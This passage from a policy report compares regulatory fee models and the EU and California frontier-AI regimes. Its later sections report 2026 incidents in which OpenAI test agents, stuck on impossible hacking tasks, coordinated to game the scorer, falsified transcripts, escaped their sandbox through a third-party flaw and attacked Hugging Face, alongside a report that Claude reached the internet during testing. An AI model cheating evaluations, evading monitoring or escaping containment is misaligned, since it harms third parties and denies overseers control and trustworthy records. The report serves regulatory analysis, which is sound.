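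The regulator also made better use of the staff it had. It let less qualified inspectors work supervised by class 3 inspectors and replaced some correspondence with meetings. It published guidance written with the industry, including a June 2026 document on the detail an application needs.

Roe had expected to clear nearly all of the 91 old cases by Christmas 2025, but 40 were left on 22 December. By 25 February the official count was down to three, partly because the regulator had moved 18 into a separate category of complex cases (Building Safety Regulator (2026)).

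New-build waits have roughly halved since autumn 2025 but are still well over the 12-week limit. Waits for remediation have fallen less and are four times the limit. The total backlog grew from 1,019 applications in March 2025 to 1,706 in October 2026, according to BCIS's *Latest building control approval application data* (2026).

New-build waits may also lengthen again. Developers rushed to apply before a new levy on housebuilding took effect on 1 October 2026, and a month later the regulator had 183 live new-build cases, up from 138 in June. It had decided 42 in the previous 12 weeks. At that rate it would need a year to clear the queue. It would need about 37 weeks if 17 applications were also withdrawn or found invalid every 12 weeks, as happened between April and June.

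### Pressure on the standard

A regulator with a long queue can hire more assessors, wait for better applications or require less of applicants. Only the last is quick, and the government had good reasons to want speed.

On 27 January 2026 the government moved the regulator out of HSE into a separate body answerable to the housing ministry. Staff formally transferred in June, according to the UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026). Ministers wanted a body concerned only with building safety. But the same ministry is responsible for building the 1.5 million homes, and members of the Lords committee asked whether the move would weaken the regulator's independence. The minister, Samantha Dixon, replied that the Act protects the regulator's decisions from ministerial direction. Ministers therefore cannot order it to approve a particular tower, but they can still press for faster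 decisions in general.

The regulator has also adopted a target of approving at least 65% of applications in 2026 (Construction Management's *Building Safety Regulator reports strong gateway 2 approval numbers* (2026)). This is an odd target for a safety regulator, because it can meet the target either by helping developers submit better designs or by passing worse ones. The regulator took what it called a pragmatic approach to disputed old cases, working towards a solution instead of rejecting them, and it approved 83% of the old cases it decided (Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2025)).

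The regulator also makes more use of approvals with conditions, which let construction start while the developer settles outstanding details. Roe said that these details do not affect whether the project can go ahead safely, and that nobody may occupy the building until the developer has supplied them. The regulator planned to approve large projects in stages, starting with the foundations. Hackitt supported further stages, and the Lords committee thought that demanding so much of the design in advance had been an overcorrection. The risk is that the regulator will find it much harder to refuse approval once a tower is half built than when it is still a drawing. HSE had the same problem with working oil platforms in 1995.

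Approval rates have risen sharply, but the headline figures overstate the rise. The regulator reported approving 91% of new-build applications in the 12 weeks to 1 August 2026, but FIS (2026) noted that such rates leave out invalid and withdrawn applications. With those included, the new-build rate was about 68%, compared with 23% in the first 18 months.

Better guidance or a more lenient regulator could explain that rise, and the published figures are not enough to tell which. An independent team could find out by reassessing a sample of approved designs from 2024 and 2026 without knowing which year each came from.

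Licensing frontier AI models would involve far fewer applications, but the shortage of assessors could be just as severe, because developers employ many of the people qualified to assess models. Delays at the regulator would then hold up every developer. The law could at least avoid repeating the mistake made with fire alarms and cladding by letting developers fix a dangerous fault in a released model without waiting for approval.

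## Who pays: fees charged to regulated firms

Many regulators charge the companies they regulate for the cost of assessors and inspectors, an arrangement called cost recovery. HSE (2026) gives the usual justification, that those who create a risk should pay for regulating it. Charges can also let a regulator hire more staff as its workload grows, without competing with schools and hospitals for taxpayers' money.

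The enforcement model affects how a regulator can charge companies. It has an obvious reason to bill a company that applies for approval or submits a safety report that the regulator's specialists must examine. Under a general duty, companies file nothing, so the regulator has to rely on taxes, charge every company a levy, or bill only the companies it finds breaking the law.

The table compares the main designs. HSE's rates took effect in April 2026. The figures for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses Britain's nuclear sites, come from its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve new medicines before companies can sell them. Its *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists the current rates, and its *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* gives the share of its costs that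 fees cover. NOPSEMA's *Industry levies and fees* describes the Australian offshore scheme.

| Scheme | What triggers payment | Current charge | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, offshore installations | Time spent on assessment and inspection | £332 an hour | Full cost of the chargeable work |
| HSE, chemical sites | Time spent on assessment and inspection | £218 an hour | Full cost of the chargeable work |
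| HSE, Fee for Intervention | A material breach of safety law | £188 an hour | Work on breaches only |
| ONR | Regulating a nuclear site or assessing a licence applicant | The cost of the work | 93% of ONR's income |
| NOPSEMA | Each facility every year, some submissions, some accident investigations | Varies with the facility and the submission | Levies are the intended source of funding |
| FDA, prescription drugs | An application, then each approved product every year | $4.6 million per application with clinical data; $416,857 a year per product | 77% of the cost of drug review |

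### Hourly bills

If HSE spent 500 hours assessing a document, an offshore operator would pay £166,000 and a chemical company £109,000. Both sums are small compared with the £5 million to £6 million per installation that the first offshore safety case regulations cost the industry. Hourly charging gives companies a reason to submit clear documents, because every query from an assessor adds to the bill.

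The drawback is that a slow assessor brings in more money than a quick one. HSE aims only to cover its costs, but the company still pays for any inefficiency. Offshore, where HSE has no deadline for its decision, a slow assessment delays the operator and increases its fees. Australia partly remedies this by requiring NOPSEMA to report every year on the cost-effectiveness of its work, have an independent auditor check the report and send a copy to every company that pays a levy.

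HSE's hourly rates range from £77 for classifying explosives for transport to £332 for offshore work, according to its list of charges. HSE sets its main rates to recover costs, so part of the gap probably reflects differences in what specialists cost. An AI regulator that had to recruit from frontier developers might need to charge more than any of these rates.

Charges to regulated firms can fund most of a regulator's work, as they do at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). In the year to March 2026, the nuclear industry provided £98.5 million of ONR's £105.5 million income. A government grant of £4.6 million covered work that ONR may not charge for, such as fire safety and some transport regulation. ONR can recover so much because it supervises each site for decades after granting the licence, and charges for that supervision.

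Fees may not raise enough for future investment, a problem the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) lists among its strategic risks. ONR has borrowed from the government for capital spending, and it began reviewing its funding after a national review of nuclear regulation in 2025. An AI regulator would face this problem from the start, since it would have to hire experts and build tests before it had anything to charge for. Taxpayers would probably have to lend or give it the money.

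### Levies and annual fees

An annual levy brings in money even when companies submit nothing. NOPSEMA charges an annual safety case levy on every offshore facility, including licensed pipelines. When an investigation of an accident or dangerous occurrence passes a set threshold, NOPSEMA also charges the operator for it. All its offshore levies rose by 13% in July 2024, after the responsible minister approved its cost forecast. In NOPSEMA's *Increase to offshore Industry levies* (2024), the chief executive explained that the authority needed more specialists, particularly to assess companies' environment plans.

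The FDA charges an annual fee for approved products and a separate fee for each application. It plans to raise 80% of its fee income from approved products and 20% from applications. This split kept its income stable in 2024, when applications brought in 25% less than estimated but approved products brought in 6% more, leaving the total almost exactly on target. A regulator that depended on applications alone would have had to cut spending sharply or draw on its reserves.

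In the year to September 2025, the FDA spent $1.36 billion of fees and $399 million of taxpayers' money on reviewing drugs, which paid for the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff. The fees go into a common pool, so a company doesn't pay for its own reviewer. Congress lets the FDA spend the fees only if it also spends at least as much tax money on drug review as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation. For 2025 that minimum was $288 million.

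The FDA can waive fees for small businesses submitting their first application and for other applicants that could not reasonably pay. Drugs for rare diseases are usually exempt from the application fee. In 2025 these exceptions covered about 43% of applications, counting two half-fee applications as one. The remaining applicants and the makers of approved drugs bear the cost.

Fee income does not guarantee that a regulator can hire the staff it needs. By the end of that year, the FDA's main drug centre had hired only one of the four extra reviewers it had planned to hire to handle a growing workload.

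### Billing only the companies that break the law

HSE introduced Fee for Intervention in 2012 for workplaces under the general duty. An employer pays only if an inspector finds a material breach, meaning a contravention of safety law, according to Designing Buildings' *Fee for intervention FFI*. Taxpayers pay for visits that find nothing wrong. The fee covers the time HSE spends identifying the breach and helping the employer fix it, so a breach that took HSE 15 hours would cost the employer £2,820.

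This gives HSE a financial reason to find breaches. Inspectors may be tempted to charge employers when advice would have been enough, and employers who expect a bill may be less willing to discuss problems openly. An independent review nevertheless judged the scheme a success and, according to Designing Buildings, found no "viable alternative" that would shift the cost from taxpayers to those who break the law.

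That conclusion depends heavily on the aim. A levy on all employers would also spare taxpayers the cost, but law-abiding companies would pay most of it, so hardly any scheme except a fee for breaches could meet that aim. The finding doesn't settle whether the fee changes how inspectors behave.

A breach fee would also raise too little from a handful of AI developers. Ten inspectors each billing 1,500 hours a year at HSE's rate would bring in £2.8 million, and only if every hour concerned a breach. In a year when every developer obeyed the law, the regulator would collect no fees and still have to pay its experts.

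### Do paying companies control the regulator?

Critics of cost recovery worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The danger is greatest when companies can choose who checks them, as English builders often could before the Grenfell fire. But an oil company cannot swap HSE for a more lenient regulator, and a drug company that wants to sell in the United States has to deal with the FDA.

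Fee rules can also avoid rewarding a regulator for approving products. A drug company pays when it submits its application, and FDA keeps the fee even if it reviews the drug and rejects it. Only approved products incur annual fees, but FDA sets its fees to raise a total determined by a legal formula, so an extra approved product mostly spreads the same total over more payers.

ONR gets 93% of its income from the industry, but in 2025–26 it still moved Hartlepool nuclear power station into its most intensive level of supervision, which is somewhat reassuring. That year it also worked with the industry and others on applying the reasonable-practicability test more proportionately, to reduce "unnecessary regulatory burden". This could be sensible reform or the beginning of regulatory capture. The government was pushing in the same direction through its growth policy, so the fees may have had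 little to do with it.

The drug industry has the most influence over FDA when Congress is due to renew the fee law, which it must do every five years. The current law expires in September 2027. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* explains that before each renewal FDA writes a "commitment letter" listing what it will do in return for the fees. Its most recent promises, which the industry praised, included earlier meetings with companies and over 200 new staff. The article credits the fee laws with faster reviews and a more cooperative relationship between FDA and the industry. Better communication may well improve reviews, but an agency that would lose 77% of its drug review funding if the law lapsed is in a weak position to refuse the industry's requests.

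### Drugs approved just before the deadline

In return for the fees, FDA agreed to deadlines for its reviews. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (New England Journal of Medicine, 2008) found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. One plausible explanation is that reviewers who are short of time leave difficult questions unresolved.

The FDA found mistakes in Carpenter's data. Carpenter acknowledged them but said that the FDA's own records also contained errors and that the corrected figures supported the same conclusion, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety*. Those figures covered 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, of which 15%, or about 13 drugs, were later flagged for severe safety problems. With so few drugs flagged, reclassifying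 three or four of them could change the result noticeably.

The dispute continued over a second study. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that FDA's decisions piled up before deadlines, and again linked time pressure to later safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected in *Time Enough for Safety* that the study contained clear data errors and left out obvious confounding variables, meaning factors that affect both the timing of a decision and the safety of the drug. For example, a drug with ambiguous trial results might take longer to review and also be more dangerous. It would then tend to reach the deadline and cause harm later, even if the deadline did not affect the quality of the review.

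Deadlines probably bunch decisions together, as HSE's did offshore in 1995. It is much less certain that FDA's deadlines made drugs less safe, and the two studies do not isolate the effect of payment. A government can charge fees without promising a decision date, as Britain does offshore. Companies will still ask for a date, which seems reasonable after the long waits for approval of high-rise buildings.

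### Paying for AI oversight

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft of June 2026, would combine taxes and fees. It would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests advanced AI models. CAISI's current appropriation is $15 million, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, so the full amount would increase its budget nearly sevenfold. Congress would still have to provide the money each year, because an authorisation only permits spending.

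CAISI could also charge large frontier developers and independent verification organizations, the private auditors it would license to check those developers. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives no fee amounts. CAISI could simply charge the auditors for their licences. Developers would not need its approval to release a model, so they would probably have to be charged an annual levy.

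The companies could easily afford the fees. The developer in the earlier examples, with a turnover of $50 billion, takes in the whole $100 million in less than 18 hours. Even a regulator as expensive as the FDA's drug review, at $1.76 billion a year, would cost five such developers only 0.7% of their combined turnover.

How the bill is divided matters more for smaller companies. If five developers shared $100 million equally, each would pay $20 million. That is 0.04% of revenue for the $50 billion company but 4% for one just above $500 million, the threshold above which the draft treats a developer as large. Under a levy of 0.1% of revenue, the larger company would pay $50 million and the smaller one about $500,000.

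Neither method would charge a start-up that earns $100 million and spends $2 billion on research, because its revenue is below the threshold. Yet its models might need as much scrutiny as a larger rival's. A levy based on research spending or computing power would match the regulator's workload more closely.

If Congress chose approval instead, it could charge developers a fee for each model. To raise $100 million from five developers that each submitted four models a year, the fee would have to be $5 million, which is close to FDA's fee for a new drug. But the income would fall whenever a developer delayed a release, and developers would have a reason to present a new model as an update to an old one. Congress could reduce both problems by covering most of the cost with an annual levy and charging a smaller fee for each application.

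The draft creates a greater risk of capture through its auditors than through CAISI's fees. Each large developer would have to retain a licensed auditor, and if it can choose which one, the auditors will compete for its business much as building inspectors did before Grenfell. CAISI could revoke the licence of an auditor that was not independent, but only if it detected the problem. Congress could remove much of the auditors' incentive to favour developers by having CAISI assign the auditors and pay them from a pool that the developers fund.

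## The European Union: AI developers report, the regulator may intervene

The European Union's AI Act lets a company release a powerful AI model without prior approval. The developer must assess and reduce the model's risks and report on them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The Commission may then ask questions, test the model or have it taken off the market. The British regime for chemical sites is the most similar, except that the Commission doesn't have to examine the reports it receives.

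### What the Act requires

The heaviest duties fall on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

Under *Article 55*, the provider of such a model must test it with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing, releasing or using the model, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to Future of Life Institute's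 *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Article 55 does not define how much mitigation is enough. The detail is in the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter was drafted by independent experts. A developer that signs the code can rely on it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that does not sign must use other adequate means to show the Commission that it complies.

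### The developer's own limits on risk

A signatory first writes a framework, a document describing how it will assess and reduce systemic risk. The *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the framework to divide risks into tiers, describe the safeguards needed at each tier and explain which risks the developer will accept. One tier might cover models that could help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far.

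The developer itself confirms the framework, at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. Before release, it must also carry out a full risk assessment, which means identifying the systemic risks, analysing each one and deciding whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the risks again. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) calls the outcome a "go/no-go" decision, and the developer makes that decision.

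The developer then sends the AI Office a model report on the risks it found and how it dealt with them. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, says the report is due before the model goes on the market. The report must also cover how the developer has used the model in building or overseeing other models, and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. These details could warn the AI Office about risks inside the company that customers would never see.

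No step in this procedure requires approval. The provider's duties under Article 55 do not include getting permission, and the code leaves the decision to proceed with the developer. It also requires the developer's framework to state whether outside parties, including governments, have any influence on the decision to release a model, and a developer could apparently answer that they have none.

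### Compared with a chemical site

| | Chemical-site safety report | AI model report |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The law requires all necessary measures, and the regulator writes the assessment criteria | The law requires mitigation, and the developer proposes which remaining risks are acceptable |
| What the regulator must do with the report | Examine it and send conclusions | The Act does not require a reply |
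| Whether the company must wait | Yes for a new site, usually no for an existing one | No |
| Routine checks | Planned inspections | None required |
| When the regulator stops the company | It must do so if safety measures are seriously deficient | It may do so if it thinks this necessary and appropriate |

Whether a developer has to wait matters most for new models. Like a new chemical plant, a model more capable than any before it may bring hazards that nobody has examined, but under the Act its developer can release it on the day the regulator receives the report.

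A good argument against making developers wait is that a frontier developer may replace its best model several times in the 12 months that HSE allows itself to assess a report on a new chemical site. But the Act could have required a shorter wait, or at least a reply from the AI Office. A developer that hears nothing cannot tell whether an official found its report convincing or never read it.

### How close this comes to reasonable practicability

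The Act imposes a general duty on developers to mitigate systemic risk and mostly lets them choose how. This duty differs from the British one in when a developer may stop mitigating.

The British test requires a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, whereas the code requires a developer to add safeguards only until the risk is acceptable by the developer's own criteria. A developer whose framework accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year could apparently leave out the $200 million safeguard described in the discussion of fines. A British-style duty with a disproportion factor of 10 would require that safeguard.

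The code partly closes this gap by often requiring suitable measures to match "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. In one respect this is stricter than Britain's reliance on good practice that HSE has already recognised. Under the code, a developer's efforts should also be proportionate to the risk, but a large developer has no general excuse based on cost. If one company introduced an effective safeguard, the AI Office could ask its rivals why they had not done the same.

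This works only when somebody has already adopted the safeguard. A British inspector can also ask about a measure that no company has tried. The Commission can question whether a developer's limits on risk satisfy Article 55, but neither the Act nor the code provides a calculation for deciding this. The Act therefore falls well short of a duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, although the Commission could move it closer by rejecting lax criteria and insisting on the best available safeguards.

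### Powers since August 2026

The Commission's first power, under Article 91, is to request the developer's safety documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The Commission must set a deadline in the request and warn the developer of the fines for false or incomplete answers.

*Article 92* lets the AI Office, after consulting a board of national representatives, evaluate a model either to judge compliance when the information it has received is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. The *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets the Commission demand access for evaluators to the model's weights and source code, along with whatever access the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the developer cannot see which tests the evaluators run.

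With this access, a regulator could test a developer's safeguards instead of relying on the company's account of them. If the Commission hires outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI provider in the previous 12 months.

If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, *Article 93* allows the Commission to request safeguards. The Commission may also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are requests, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. It can instead accept a developer's offer to reduce a systemic risk and make that promise binding. This would resemble the offshore duty to follow an accepted safety case, but would cover only what the developer had promised.

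The Commission can request a particular safeguard against systemic risk only after it has evaluated the model. The first part of Article 93 lets it demand compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, but does not mention Article 55. That requirement to evaluate first puts a heavy burden on the Commission's technical staff, although the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model without an evaluation.

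The July regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market in an emergency if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, and the evidence on first examination shows a breach of the Act. HSE's prohibition notice is easier to use because it does not require a breach. A developer might challenge the emergency power in court because it appears in a regulation about procedures for evaluations and fines rather than in Article 93.

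The Commission can use the emergency power before a release only if it knows about the danger in time. The code's two-week deadline applies to the framework, which describes the company's general approach. If a model report arrives just before release, the AI Office has almost no time to find a flaw in it.

### The first inquiry

Accidents during development gave the Commission its first challenge. In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from a test and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

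Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the inquiry public in October. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

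Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. If the Commission proposes a fine, each company will have at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

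The inquiry shows that the AI Office will use its powers when voluntary answers are poor. But the inquiry is also slow. Formal proceedings will open at least five months after OpenAI's disclosure, although the Commission had no enforcement powers until August.

### Does the Act cover testing?

Both incidents happened during tests, and the Act exempts much research and testing. Its text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service, as well as models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends the exclusion to research and testing aimed at a product. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research before their release. On a plain reading, the law does not cover an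 unreleased model that escapes from a test, and lawyers argued this in October.

The Commission may answer, according to Bloomberg's sources, that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this, because it covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development. Under the code, developers should also assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release.

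*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), by Pistillo of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, offers a way to reconcile these provisions. It argues that the Act covers a model that a company puts to work internally, unless the model's sole purpose is scientific research. Testing the model before the company does so would arguably remain exempt. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) similarly says that some models built into a company's own systems count as being on the market, and that the exception for purely internal processes does not apply to models with systemic risk.

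The developer's defence may depend largely on which models escaped. If a model was already on sale, its developer can hardly argue that the test came before release. The defence is much stronger if the model was unreleased. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but a company could reply that it meant the test to be closed and that the agent escaped by accident.

A broad exemption would leave a serious gap, because an AI agent can attack other people's computers before its developer sells access to it, just as a chemical plant can explode while engineers are commissioning it. If the companies' reading is right, the Commission could examine a model's safety at release but could do little about the earlier period, when these agents did their damage.

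### Forty safety staff

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in mid-2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office and can alert it to systemic risks. The European Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

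The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. They assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. On that assumption, the present unit has roughly three to eight people per provider. This looks generous beside the nearly two people per offshore installation that HSE planned for, but the AI unit has to evaluate new kinds of technology, develop its own tests and investigate incidents as well as read reports.

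If 15 developers each released four models a year, and each report took 500 hours to assess (the figure used earlier to illustrate HSE's fees), the 60 reports would take 30,000 hours. That would occupy 20 people working 1,500 hours a year each, which is half the safety unit's staff, not counting any time spent testing models. With only five developers, the same work would take about seven people.

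The workload could grow much faster than the staff. The drafters warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and they urged the Commission to narrow the rules to the most advanced ones. They also reported that the office's staff were so busy meeting urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier. An assessor who hasn't followed those developments will struggle to judge whether a developer's safeguards are still state of the art.

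Getting access has been slow too. In September 2026 Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported a three-month delay. The Commission can now compel access, but it still needs staff who know how to use it. The drafters recommended copying Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models but has no regulations to enforce. It pays technical staff far more than is usual in government, hires them quickly and has sent recruiters to California.

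## California and other US states: published safety plans and legal action

US state laws on frontier AI go less far than the European Union's. They require a developer to publish a safety plan and follow it, but largely let the developer decide what the plan contains. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, was the first. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that Governor Gavin Newsom called it a blueprint for other states. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act follow the same pattern.

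### What the laws require

SB 53's main duties apply to developers that earn over $500 million a year and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which safeguards they use and how they protect the model's weights from theft. The law defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.

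The California Legislature's analysis of the bill lists the other main duties. Developers must publish a transparency report on their models and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and they may not punish employees who report dangers. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. New York allows 72 hours. Illinois also requires audits by independent third parties.

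All three states can penalise a developer for breaking its own plan, but not for writing a plan that does too little. Suppose one developer promises to spend four weeks testing whether each new model can hack into computers, but stops after three. Another promises one week and completes it. California could penalise the first developer but not the second, even though the first tested for three times as long. An auditor who only compared each company's conduct with its plan would also fault only the first.

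The laws therefore give developers a reason to promise little. Offshore operators have one too, but HSE can refuse an inadequate safety case. California can object if a framework leaves out a required topic, but it has no clear power to reject a framework that covers a topic poorly. Publication adds some pressure, because customers, employees and rival companies can read and compare the plans.

### The duty California rejected

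In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed such a risk.

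A court applying SB 1047 would have considered whether the developer followed its plan, how good the plan was, and how it compared with the plans of similar developers. A developer that promised only a week of testing would have had to defend that choice.

Reasonable care is still a weaker standard than reasonable practicability. American courts often ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent, which amounts to a disproportion factor of 1. Reasonable care would probably not require the $200 million safeguard in the discussion of fines, because its benefit was $50 million.

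| What the developer does | SB 53 | SB 1047 (vetoed) | British general duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks its published plan | Breach | Breach | Breach only if the promised measure was reasonably practicable |
| Follows its plan but omits a safeguard that costs less than its benefit | No breach | Breach if the remaining risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Breach |
| Follows its plan but omits a safeguard that costs four times its benefit | No breach | Probably no breach | Breach if the disproportion factor is above 4 |

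### The attack on Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account of how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July 2026. Two investigators from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a third from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack with its usual safeguards reduced. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, an environment designed to isolate it from the internet and the other agents. Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness offered no way in.

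The agents could all install software from the same internal store, which did not hide one user's activity from another. Agents stuck on impossible tasks searched the store for ways to cheat and found traces of other agents. On the evening of 8 July, one agent began posting messages there by creating folders. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had joined in, and together they had posted over 70,000 messages and files.

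Within hours the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, which would have let them answer any task. But they expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had found a flag in the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not included that check, but the agents spent days trying to get around it. They tried to replace the target software, alter their transcripts and interfere with the scoring. One agent coordinated the work and sent hundreds of assignments to others.

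The sandbox's only link to the outside was a piece of third-party software. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), the models found a flaw in it on 9 July and reached the internet. Two days later they attacked Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and another previously unknown flaw. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and METR found that agents joined even though they recognised it was outside their assigned task.

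Hugging Face thought the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets and that it found no other effect on customers' models, data or applications.

| 2026 | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | The agents attack Hugging Face | 0 |
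| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose models were responsible | 5 |
| 21 July | OpenAI says the models were its own | 10 |
| 26 August | METR and OpenAI publish separate reports | 46 |
| 30 September | California serves a subpoena on OpenAI | 81 |
| 16 November | California sues | 128 |

### California's lawsuit

California is suing the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in the San Francisco Superior Court. The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other law concerns public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares.

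OpenAI may not have had to report the attack under SB 53. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI could dispute whether that met either condition.

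The complaint's first main allegation is that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, so the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It says OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The second is that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring while breaking its internal policies. The state also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

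California wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. It also wants OpenAI to repay money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the violations and pay penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

The size of those penalties depends mostly on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control against both defendants, they would owe $400,000. If it counted a million misled customers instead, they would owe $5 billion.

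OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. The case has barely begun, and the allegations remain unproven. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after the state serves them with a complaint.

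### What the investigators could obtain

California took about four months to sue, much less than the nearly six years between the Wessex Water explosion and the company's guilty plea. But a complaint does not change how a company tests its models, and a contested case can take years. The state says the models OpenAI is now developing are drastically more advanced than those on the market.

The voluntary investigation was faster and seems to have obtained much more evidence. Over three visits and six days at OpenAI, the METR team obtained about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and the agents' messages to each other. The state says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. That is one side's account. The court can order OpenAI to hand over more, but a British inspector could have entered the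 premises and demanded documents in the first week.

However, METR's access depended on OpenAI's goodwill. OpenAI set the period the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR says that nothing important was removed without an explicit note. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned remedies or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. METR also admits that its editorial decisions took account of the risk that developers would stop inviting outsiders in. A fuller investigation would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks such an investigation could take weeks or months.

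### Can a court judge the safeguards?

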